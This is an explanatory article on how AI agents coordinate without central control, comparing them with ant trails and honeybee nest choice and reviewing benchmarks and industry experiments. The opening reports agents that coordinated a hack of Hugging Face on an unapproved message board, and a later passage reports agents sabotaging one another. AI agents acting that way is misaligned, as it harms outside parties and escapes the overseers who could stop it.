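# Coordination among many AI agents without central control, and its effects on collective decisions

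## What decentralized coordination among AI agents means

Decentralized coordination means that the members of a group get something done together without anyone directing their individual steps. Ant colonies and markets work this way, and so now do groups of AI agents, which are programs that can work on a task for hours, operate other software and write to one another. Some of these groups are deliberate experiments, in which a laboratory sets dozens of agents to find security flaws or prove theorems and lets them divide the work. Others are unexpected. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days on a message board that nobody had approved, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Such groups can also take part in public debate, where readers may mistake them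 for many separate people.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it, an ability it acquires through training on enormous amounts of writing and computer code. On its own, it does nothing between requests and keeps nothing from them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains that a trained model behaves like a mathematical function without memory. Each input therefore has to include everything the model should take into account.

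Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code called a harness. The harness assembles the input, passes it to the model, reads the reply and carries out any action it requests, using tools such as a web search, a file system or a program that executes code. Suppose the task is to find out why a piece of software crashes. The model might first request a search for a certain file. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then requests an edit, and the harness makes it and runs the tests. This cycle continues until the model replies that the job is finished. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes this loop formally. At step t, the model maps the history h(t) to an action a(t), the environment returns an observation o(t), and the harness appends both, so that h(t+1) = h(t) + (a(t), o(t)). This history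 is the agent's working memory. When it grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness has to cut it, so many agents also keep notes in files or databases.

An agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and sending messages. When agent A writes to agent B, B's harness (the software that runs its model) adds the text to B's history, where it can affect B's next action just as a search result can. Agents can also communicate indirectly through a shared record, such as a forum, a code repository or a wiki, which many agents can read and write. Because the model retains nothing between calls, a shared record can serve as memory for a whole group, and it can remain after the agents that wrote it have stopped running.

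### Who assigns, who sees, who can stop

"Central control" is a loose term that covers three powers: assigning the work, seeing the state of the whole system and stopping it. When control is fully central, one party holds all three. That party is the coordinator, an agent, program or person that assigns work to the others and combines their results. (Most technical papers say "orchestrator".) *InconLens* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing agent systems, describes the usual form, in which the coordinator breaks a request into intermediate goals, hands subtasks to specialized helpers, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or end the run. Kim and colleagues add that a coordinator's rules also determine whether it may overrule a helper and whether anything carries over in memory from one round to the next.

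How much this restricts the helpers depends on how the agents are connected. In the centralized set-up of *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study of how much each agent contributes to a team's result, a helper sees only its own conversation and the coordinator's messages. Helpers cannot contact one another. Everything passes through the coordinator, which makes it a good place to catch errors, but work can also pile up there.

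Independent parallel agents work without anyone directing them, but they hardly coordinate, because they never communicate. In *Agents that Matter*, each agent attempts the entire task alone, and the system returns the first attempt that succeeds. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a version in which each agent looks for security flaws in a different body of code. Someone outside the group divides the work before the agents start and gathers the results at the end.

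Anthropic compared that method with a group of peers. It gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, an identical prompt, the same 15 open-source projects and a shared forum. No one told any agent where to look. The agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Each could learn what the others were doing from what they wrote on the forum. The group still had one central element, a separate arbiter agent that ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where mathematics agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a library that received the source file of every successful submission. They also had a channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody actively monitored it, so people with the power to stop the group could have missed a warning there.

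A forum gives every agent a view of the whole group, which no agent has when each exchanges messages only with a few neighbors. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests language-model agents under this restriction, on problems that include agreeing on a single value and electing a leader. Because information travels only one link per round, the number of rounds these two problems require grows at least in proportion to the network's diameter, the distance between the two agents that are farthest apart. In a chain of 100 agents, the ends are 99 links apart. If one agent instead serves as a hub linked to the other 99, no two agents are more than two links apart. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) restricts agents further, placing them in a grid world where they sense only their immediate surroundings and can communicate very little.

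Kim and colleagues call a system decentralized when every agent messages every other agent. This suits small teams, where there are few pairs of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, but 45 form 990, so a large group has good reason to use a shared record or limit which agents message each other.

| Arrangement | Who assigns the work | Who sees the whole | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with helpers | The coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator, in any round |
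| Independent parallel agents | Whoever launches them, once, at the start | Nobody until the results come in | Whoever launches them |
| Peers with a shared record | The agents, through what they post and take up | Any reader, as far as the posts are complete | No single member; the operator, by shutting down the machines |
| Peers who talk only to neighbors | Each agent for itself, from what its neighbors send | No member | No single member; an operator only if one party runs all the machines |

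The rows run roughly from central to decentralized control, and many real systems fall between them. Kim and colleagues also test a hybrid in which helpers answer to a coordinator but may talk among themselves. A hierarchy can also exist by instruction alone. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it used one version of the prompt to name one agent chief executive and tell the others to take assignments from it, although all of them kept the same access to the forum and the code. The resulting games were about as bad as those made by groups without a chief.

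A large group of agents toward the decentralized end of the spectrum is a swarm, meaning that its joint behavior comes mainly from the agents' interactions and not from a plan held by one of them.

### Control is separate from purpose

A decentralized swarm can have one owner and one goal. Anthropic chose the goal for its 45 agents and gave them all the same prompt, but nobody directed their steps. Şahin (2005) made the same distinction for robots in *Swarm Robotics*. His criteria allow an engineer to load a common program onto every robot through a global channel, as long as the channel isn't used to coordinate them afterwards.

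Some groups have neither a coordinator nor a common goal. The essay *AI: the swarm is here* (2026) makes a comparison with markets, which fit this description but still pool information that no single trader has. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage one another. A decentralized group can therefore produce an outcome whether or not anyone wanted it. A person who launches a thousand agents with one aim has chosen that aim, even if the complete plan for reaching it doesn't exist anywhere.

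### From insects to language models

The term "swarm intelligence" dates from 1989, when Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang used it for cellular robotic systems, in which simple robots without a common clock cooperate on a group task. Martinoli's *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity* also credits Suzanne Hackwood, and describes how Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz widened the term ten years later to cover any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by the collective behavior of social insects. According to Şahin, Beni meant the term as a "buzz word", and insect researchers adopted it more eagerly than roboticists did.

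Social insects were an attractive model because biologists had found no central coordination in how ants lay scent trails or honeybees choose a nest site. A colony also keeps functioning when it loses members, handles different kinds of tasks, and works at many sizes. Şahin wanted robots with these properties, and he listed what a system needs to count as swarm robotics. It should have many robots, mostly alike, each poorly equipped to do the task alone and limited to local sensing and communication. He offered these criteria as yardsticks, and warned that people tend to apply new terms to existing approaches whether or not they fit.

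In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) rebuilt two classical swarm algorithms using Swarm, OpenAI's experimental framework for language-model agents. Their simulation of a flock, with only three birds and five time steps, took about 300 times as long with a language model as with ordinary code. In the other test, where ants chose between a short and a long path, the language-model version did better than a brief run of the classical one. But the experimenters supplied part of the plan, because they told each ant in its prompt whether to explore or exploit at that stage of the run.

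A group of agents on a forum fits Şahin's criteria badly. The forum is a global channel that the agents use to coordinate, and one capable agent could often do a good part of the job alone. Like an ant colony, the group has no central planner, but the differences between the two affect almost everything else about how the group behaves.

AI agents differ from ants in what their messages can contain. A scent mark conveys little more than that an ant has passed, whereas an agent can post a working proof, a tool, an objection to an earlier post or a proposal for dividing the work. An agent can also read the record, form a picture of the whole group and plan on the group's behalf, which no ant does. A decentralized group of agents may therefore produce its own coordinator, and leader election in *AgentsNet* is a formal version of that step. Anthropic also contrasts agents with people. Human organizations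 spend much of their time in meetings, whereas for an agent, passing on what it knows takes about as much effort as acting on it, and an operator can copy an agent at will.

Ants from one nest are alike, and Şahin considers likeness an advantage for a swarm. But copies of one language model, which share their training, are alike in their judgments, even on choices that seem wide open. When 30 agents based on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different histories and makers, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

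### Agreeing and being right

Those 18 agents had apparently each made the same guess. They had not decided anything together, because a collective decision requires members to influence one another and end up with one choice. The review *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* defines a collective decision as a choice between mutually exclusive alternatives that a group makes without losing its cohesion. In most of the cases it covers, each animal has only part of the information and cannot compare the alternatives itself.

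That definition doesn't require the choice to be a good one. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* measures cohesion and accuracy separately. Cohesion is the difference between the number of robots committed to option A and the number committed to option B, divided by the size of the swarm. Accuracy is the share of runs in which at least 75 percent of the robots settle on the better option. In a swarm of 100 robots, cohesion is 0.8 whether the robots split 90 to 10 in favor of the better option or the worse one, but only the first run counts as a success.

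Sometimes agreement is all that matters. In the robot study, a 75 percent majority for either option counts as accurate if both are equally good. Similarly, it doesn't matter which side of the road a country drives on as long as everyone uses the same side. According to *The wisdom of stalemates*, some animals make decisions together simply to avoid splitting up. In others, the group also chooses better than its members would alone. The standard explanation is that the members contribute different and partly uncorrelated pieces of information. AI agents with the same training and the same documents may have few such pieces to contribute.

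Even when the agents in a group have all the facts they need between them, discussion can fail to bring those facts out. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favored the worse option, while facts that only individual members held showed the other to be better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5, the strongest performer in the test, gave the better option a majority in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. With the other models the figure was between 17 and 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from chance. Anthropic likens the result to what psychologists find in human groups, where members never mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed.

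## How local rules and shared traces organize many agents

When no one assigns the work, each member of a group needs another way to know what to do next, and often the environment provides it. An ant that finds food marks its route with scent, and ants that come across the mark follow it and add their own. This is stigmergy, or coordination in which agents react to traces that others leave in the environment. Biologists first described it in termites building their nests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) follows the systems theorist Francis Heylighen in dividing it into four parts: an agent that acts, a medium that holds traces, the trace itself, and a rule that links traces to later actions. Among AI agents, the medium can be a shared record or a queue of tasks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

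### The double bridge

The best-known demonstration is an experiment with Argentine ants that Goss, Aron and Deneubourg described in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989). A bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other, connects a nest to a food source. No ant compares the branches, but the ants that happen to take the short one in both directions get home first, so it has a scent trail at both ends while the long one is still bare. The trail attracts more ants, which strengthen it.

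Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz report in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (2000) that ant colonies chose the short branch in most trials when both branches were open from the start. In another 18 trials, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The ants kept using the long branch because it already had a trail, and this species' scent lasts too long for the colony to switch. The ant *Lasius niger* depends less on scent. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that individuals turning back partway did much more to select the shorter path than trail-laying in both directions did.

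Two rules are enough to reproduce the Argentine ants' behavior. The first is a choice rule from Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group. If A and B are the amounts of trace on the two branches, an ant takes branch A with probability

P(A) = (h + A)² / [(h + A)² + (h + B)²]

The constant h sets how much trace it takes before the choice stops being nearly random. The exponent makes ants favor the stronger branch disproportionately, so a branch with 60 percent of a strong trace attracts more than 60 percent of the ants. Models often use an exponent of 2, although Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues note in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012) that 4 fitted one experiment in a corridor better. The second is an update rule. In each round, a share e of the old trace evaporates and the ants add new trace, so A becomes (1 − e)A plus the new trace.

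Suppose 10 ants cross per round, each leaving one unit of trace, with h = 10 and e = 0.1. The branches are equally long, but by chance A starts with 12 units and B with 8. The probability of taking A is then 22² / (22² + 18²) = 484/808, or about 0.60. On average, six ants take A and four take B. The trace becomes 0.9 × 12 + 6 = 16.8 on A and 0.9 × 8 + 4 = 11.2 on B. In the second round, 61 percent of the ants take A. The share reaches 66 percent in the fifth round, 74 percent in the tenth and 87 percent in the twentieth, and it levels off at about 99 percent. Nearly all the ants end up taking A because of its initial lead of four units, even though it is no better than B. With an exponent of 1, only 55 percent of the ants would have taken A in the first round, and the lead would have faded.

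The same rules show why evaporation matters when the better option arrives late. Suppose A is now a long branch and has been the only one for some time, so its trace has leveled off at 10/e units. A short branch then opens with no trace on it. Each ant that takes the short branch leaves two units per round because it makes the trip in half the time. The table gives the share of ants that take the short branch.

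| Round | Slow evaporation (e = 0.1) | Fast evaporation (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 26% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 51% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 79% |
| Long run | 1.3% | 95% |

With slow evaporation, the long branch holds 100 units of pheromone when the short branch opens. Fewer than one ant in 100 tries the short branch, too few to build a competing trail. With fast evaporation, the long branch holds only 20 units, so one ant in ten tries the short branch and the group switches to it within seven rounds.

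Fast evaporation can also keep the group from ever settling on a branch. With an exponent of 2, a lead between two equally good branches grows only if the total trace they can hold, the number of ants per round divided by e, exceeds 2h. At e = 0.5 the total is 20, which only equals 2h, so the earlier lead of 12 to 8 slowly fades and the group never settles. Engineers who borrowed the ants' method for finding short routes mostly accepted this risk. Bonabeau and colleagues write that they had to raise evaporation above any biologically plausible rate, and a typical setting in their simplest algorithm removes half the trace in every iteration.

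The choice rule describes what happens at a fork, but a single ant may follow a simpler rule. Perna and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already passed. An ant's turn was proportional to the difference between the scent on its left and right, divided by the sum of the two, with no built-in extra preference for the stronger side. Ants also veer at random, and the team showed mathematically that proportional turning and random veering together produce the steeper curve seen at forks, so a group can respond more sharply than any of its members.

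### Traces among language-model agents

Older software agents needed a list of possible moves for each task to react to traces. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) points out that a language model can instead read a description of a local problem and propose an improvement, whether to a meeting schedule or a piece of code.

Agents may coordinate this way without knowing that other agents are present. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store in which they could save values under names. The prompt described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the four needed each other's results. In one run, one of them could work out that one number was 34, the other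 could work out that a second number was 39, and both had to report the product. Each saved its own number, checked the store again, found an entry it had not written, and used it to submit 1,326.

In one comparison, pairs of agents with a shared store succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair succeeded in either version. Removing one clause from the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", reduced the number of runs in which agents based on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Without the clause, the agents still looked at the store once, at the start, when it was empty. Unlike an ant, which can hardly avoid the scent of the trail it is walking along, an agent sees a shared record only when it decides to look. Models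 also differed in whether they saved an intermediate result at all, but once an entry was there to see, some agent read it in 493 of 501 runs.

### How honeybees choose a nest

Honeybees coordinate mostly through direct signals. In spring a colony divides, and the queen leaves with thousands of bees to find a new home. Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* how Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of a swarm that had settled outside his institute. Unlike successful foragers, the dancers carried no nectar or pollen. They were scouts, dancing to advertise possible nest sites.

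A scout bee dances more intensely the better its site seems, which draws more scouts to that site. Most bees in the colony never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*. The swarm therefore compares sites through the scouts' dances rather than relying on any one bee to compare them. When a scout committed to one site meets a scout dancing for another, it may give the dancer a stop signal, and a dancer that receives several becomes uncommitted again. The swarm has decided when the scouts committed to one site reach a quorum, a threshold that can be well short of unanimity.

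*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of this process. Let xᵢ be the proportion of bees committed to site i, and let xᵤ be the proportion still uncommitted. Then

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − αᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

The first term covers bees that discover the site for themselves, and the second covers those that dancers recruit. The third is the loss of scouts that give up on their own, which plays the same role as pheromone evaporation in ants. The last is the loss of scouts to stop signals from supporters of other sites.

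Stop signals help bees choose between two equally good sites. If 45 percent of the bees support one site and 35 percent the other, each supporter of the second site meets more opponents than a supporter of the first, so it is more likely to abandon its choice. The smaller group therefore loses a larger share of its supporters, which breaks the deadlock. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that in foraging, where bees use stop signals to warn of danger or worsening conditions, one signal rarely ends a dance, but many together reduce recruitment. The group can therefore drop a bad option without being swayed by one bee's mistaken signal.

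### Untrained models in a swarm

Early tests found that language models, although far more capable than insects, were not necessarily good at working in a swarm. In 2025, *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* tested 13 models on SwarmBench, a benchmark with five tasks: pursuing prey, synchronizing, foraging, flocking and transport. Each agent saw a five-by-five square of cells around itself and could send short anonymous messages to nearby agents. No model was best at all five tasks. In the transport task, where agents had to push an irregular obstacle out of an exit together, only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on average.

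The agents formed traffic jams around food or gathered in clusters that shared nothing with the rest of the group. Some lost track of the nest because their memory held only the last five observations. A group of 16 did better than a group of eight at pushing a simpler, square obstacle, but adding agents made foraging worse as they got in one another's way. An agent's next move was often easier to predict from the messages it received than from what it saw. But the group's success was only weakly related to the content of those messages, and much more strongly related to how the agents moved.

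*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination in calculation instead of movement. The data for each problem is split among the agents, and a run succeeds only when every agent submits the correct answer for the whole problem. The 30 tasks come in three levels. In Level I, which includes finding the largest number, one agent can collect everyone's partial result. In Level II, which includes running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbors. In Level III, which includes sorting a list spread across the whole group, any agent may need data from any other.

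The team ran three open-weight models from 2025, all well behind the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three, succeeded 61 percent of the time with two agents and 18 percent with 100. It never solved a Level III task with 50 or more agents. Part of the drop occurs because the problems grow with the group, so the team also tested a single agent with all the data. On Level III problems sized for 50 agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 27 percent of the time, while the group never succeeded.

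The agents often found a sensible way to communicate. When searching for a maximum, they began sending their results to one agent without being told to. Many then failed at the next step, most often by submitting an answer before enough information had arrived. One agent in a group of 100 did so after hearing from only 28 others. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on an answer while the rest submitted 11 different ones. Giving agents a shared record did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with a shared file system (32 percent) than when every message went to everyone (40 percent), although the agents exchanged about as much information.

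### Waggle: one learned rule for every agent

These tests used models not trained for swarm work. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to act as one member of a swarm and gave every agent a copy. Their system, also called Waggle, assigns no roles and has no coordinator.

In each round, an agent sees the task, its own data, the traces that have reached it from its neighbors, any current commitment, and roughly how much of its budget is left. It also sees an action that a fixed program has proposed from the agent's own data alone. It does not learn how large the group is or who its neighbors are, and it knows their channels only by random labels that change between runs. In SwarmBench its view is again five cells by five, and in SILO-BENCH it can communicate with three others.

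The agent then chooses an action. It may also write a trace to a neighbor, and it may make or change a commitment. The model produces all of these together as one decision.

Each trace carries a claim, such as the position of the prey, along with scores for novelty, support and conflict, and a remaining lifetime of at most eight steps. Support attracts other agents as a scent trail attracts insects, conflict works like the insects' stop signal, and the limited lifetime replaces evaporation. An agent that passes on a trace cannot raise its scores, and each pass shortens the trace's lifetime by at least one step.

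The software surrounding the agents in SwarmBench also applies a kind of local quorum. It marks a claim as ready when at least two channels carry it, their total support is eight or more, they roughly agree on direction, and none signals a conflict. The test counts channels rather than independent observations, so two neighbors repeating the same sighting can satisfy it.

Zou and colleagues first trained the small model to reproduce decisions that GPT-4o, an older and larger model, had written for 6,912 of the same limited views. They then added two exercises. In the first, they relabeled a view's channels and shuffled its traces, and trained the model to make the same decision in substance. In the second, they trained it to predict the support, conflict, lifetimes and commitment that an agent's view would show one round later. After training, they removed the parts of the network that served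 only these exercises.

The table shows success on SILO-BENCH, in percent. The results are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because agents here had only three neighbors and nine rounds, and they had a program to help with their own part of the calculation.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |
| Same small model, trained to imitate ordinary agent transcripts | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 |
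| Hand-written local rule with fading traces | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Messages that do not persist | 74.7 | 67.0 | 14.3 |
| No communication | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |

With 16 agents, the simple methods did almost as well as Waggle, and in an earlier test with four to eight agents they solved every problem while Waggle solved 98 percent. Waggle's advantage appeared at 64 agents, where the hand-written rule and the temporary messages each solved only about 15 percent. More rounds of communication did not close the gap, and Waggle sent slightly fewer messages than either method. The hand-written rule includes support, inhibition, a quorum and decay, so these mechanisms are not enough unless agents also judge when to use them.

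The exact figure for 64 agents should be treated with some caution, because the same trained model scored about 68 percent on two other sets of test cases. Even in the main test, its success with 64 agents ranged from 88 percent in Level I to 17 percent in Level III. On SwarmBench, Waggle had the best combined score for pursuit, foraging and synchronization at all three group sizes, though its lead at 16 agents was within the margin of error. It also did best at transport, a task it was not trained on.

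Waggle's agents could also revise a decision after committing to it. In one pursuit run with 32 agents, the experimenters moved the target after the group had agreed on where it was. Objections peaked one round later, and by the second round more agents supported the new position than the old one. Across 40 tests with late evidence of this kind, the swarm replaced its old answer with a correct one in 36. When the experimenters removed the handling of conflict, or made commitments permanent, it recovered in none. When traces did not decay, it still recovered in 33 but took about four rounds longer. In these tests, the swarm therefore needed active contradiction to change its answer, and expiring traces made the change faster.

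When every agent follows the same rule, two agents in exactly equivalent positions act alike, so neither can become the leader. Zou and colleagues prove this for their system and confirm it on the leader-election task from *AgentsNet*, which Waggle had not trained on. Giving each agent a private random number to break ties raised Waggle's score on that task from 0.50 to 0.80.

A swarm of 64 agents is small compared with the 10,000 bees in the subtitle of Seeley and colleagues' article. Waggle's success rate on SILO-BENCH fell from 68.5 percent with 64 agents to 56.8 percent when it ran with 128 without retraining. This decline was much less steep than the hand-written rule's, but it is little evidence of how Waggle would perform with thousands of agents.

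People also designed much of what makes the swarm work, including the program that proposes each agent's action, the checks on what an agent may write, the lifetimes of traces and the thresholds for a quorum. In this same environment, a simple fixed rule solved 28 percent of SILO-BENCH tasks, the small model without special training 39 percent and the trained one 68 percent. The learned judgment clearly matters, but it has only operated in an environment built for it. Recovery held up fairly well when the experimenters delayed messages or dropped a tenth of them, but they did not test it against agents that deliberately spread false claims.

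## How well agent teams work with and without a coordinator

Teams of agents usually use more computing than single agents, so it is hard to tell whether a team did better because of how it was organized. In 2025, Anthropic built a research tool in which a coordinator sends helpers to search the web in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the tool outperformed a single agent by 90 percent on an internal test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

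### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Kim and colleagues removed this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same total budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from 2025 or earlier. The table compares the average success of three kinds of team with that of a single agent.

| Task | Independent agents | Coordinator with helpers | Peers who debate |
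|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. When a team did the same task, its coordinator told one helper to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then spent much of its budget on messages about the task.

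Independent agents did badly partly because a program joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Coordinators caught some errors. Teams with a coordinator lost track of something already established in 8 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for peers and 16 to 25 percent for single agents. The arrangement mattered a great deal on particular tasks, but over all the tasks, peers succeeded 48 percent of the time, single agents 47 percent and teams with a coordinator 46 percent.

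Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The statistical effect behind this threshold became unclear when they accounted for having only six benchmarks, and more recent teams have done well on tasks where a single agent already exceeds it.

### Searching for flaws

Agents can easily look for security flaws in parallel, since one agent missing a flaw does not spoil another's search. Anthropic compared a swarm of 45 agents, which shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, with independent agents that were each assigned part of the code. Running on the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

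Much of this difference came from where the agents searched. The independent agents had instructions to search the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the swarm's flaws were elsewhere. Counting only the core directories lowers the swarm's rate to about five flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. The methods found 275 flaws between them, and only 12 turned up in both searches, so they complemented each other well.

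The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, probably because its members could move to wherever the search seemed most promising. The independent agents had neither that freedom nor a forum, so the experiment cannot show whether the freedom or the forum helped more. The choice of model also mattered, as a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building things that have to fit together

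Anthropic's game-building experiment tested work in which one agent's mistake can break another's contribution. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent could propose a change to the shared code by opening a pull request, which takes effect only when someone merges it.

Anthropic tracked the merge fraction, which is the share of pull requests merged into the main version by the end, and code sharing, which measures how much an agent works in files that others have also written. To calculate code sharing, Anthropic takes the proportion of each file written by others, then averages across files, giving more weight to those where the agent wrote more. An agent that works only in its own files scores zero. An agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another of the same length scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 =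 0.18.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few of them. The fraction merged fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared code and merged most of it. Neither code sharing nor the fraction merged measures quality, and all the games the agents built were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that people could not follow.

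Prescribing teams for programming, artistic direction and play testing made as little difference as naming a chief executive. Anthropic does not explain why. One likely reason is that these prompts changed the agents' titles but not their tools or underlying model. A chief with the same poor sense as the other agents of what makes a game enjoyable could assign work without improving the game. Anthropic averages the merge and sharing figures over all three prompts, so it is unclear whether a chief at least helped agents combine their code.

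*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same difficulty with only two agents, each working for a different developer. In some tasks, both requests require changes to the same lines. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while the other wants it in descending order. A single line can do both, but each agent tends to write one that does only what its own developer asked for. In other tasks, the agents write separate pieces that have to connect, and the code fails if, for instance, one piece supplies a list where the other expects a dictionary. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which agents using Opus 4.8 produced final code that satisfied both developers.

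| Arrangement | Same lines | Connecting pieces | Cost on same-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 1.0 |
| Coordinator with two helpers | 58 | 77 | 1.6 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 77 | 1.2 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 1.2 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 1.1 |
| In parallel, free to send messages | 20 | 63 | 1.4 |
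| In parallel, discussing each planned change | 32 | 77 | 2.2 |
| In parallel, with messages and both requests | 56 | 83 | 2.7 |

Agents working in parallel did almost as well as a team with a coordinator when each also received the other developer's request. Results were similar on same-line tasks across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, where parallel agents given both requests averaged 48 percent and teams with a coordinator averaged 46 percent. The coordinator therefore helped mainly by knowing both requests. Peers could have learned about each other's requests by asking, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

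Taking turns worked about as well as having a coordinator and cost less, but it is impractical for large groups because the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. Unexpectedly, agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30 percent of handoffs when they could see who had made earlier edits, compared with 15 percent when they saw only the current code. They often mistook edits attributed to another agent for failed attempts at their own task. A more detailed shared record can therefore make coordination worse if agents misread the purpose of its entries.

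*CooperBench* (2026) also found that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, and called this the "curse of coordination". It identified three recurring causes, which *AECP* (2026) summarizes: agents ignore a partner's announced plan, fail to make a promised change, or never share the information that a joint decision needs. According to *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), agents tend to agree on where to edit but not on what to write there.

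### Claiming tasks from a shared list

In large software projects, agents can build some parts separately, but nobody knows exactly which ones at the start. Several teams have therefore let agents claim tasks as they go. At Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, equal agents read and updated a single coordination file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that an agent had to lock this file before changing it, and that agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

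Cursor then separated planning from execution. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which planners write no code. They divide the project into tasks and can hand a whole area to a subplanner. Workers each complete one task and report back, without contacting other workers. The system spent a week building a web browser without human intervention, and saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the busiest point.

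Even this design became faster when Cursor removed some central control. Hundreds of workers had to wait for an extra agent that checked and merged everyone's work, so the team removed that agent. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, because a single typing mistake could lead many agents to try to fix the same problem. Lin's team accepted a small, steady error rate and suggested a final clean-up before release. Cursor's results come from a series of redesigns, not a controlled comparison, and the browser was a research project that the company did not intend for outside use.

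Claiming tasks worked better in an experiment at Anthropic that had no coordinator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, in two weeks for just under $20,000. To claim a task, an agent added a small file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each task had its own file, so the agents did not have to queue for a single lock, whereas the agents at Cursor did.

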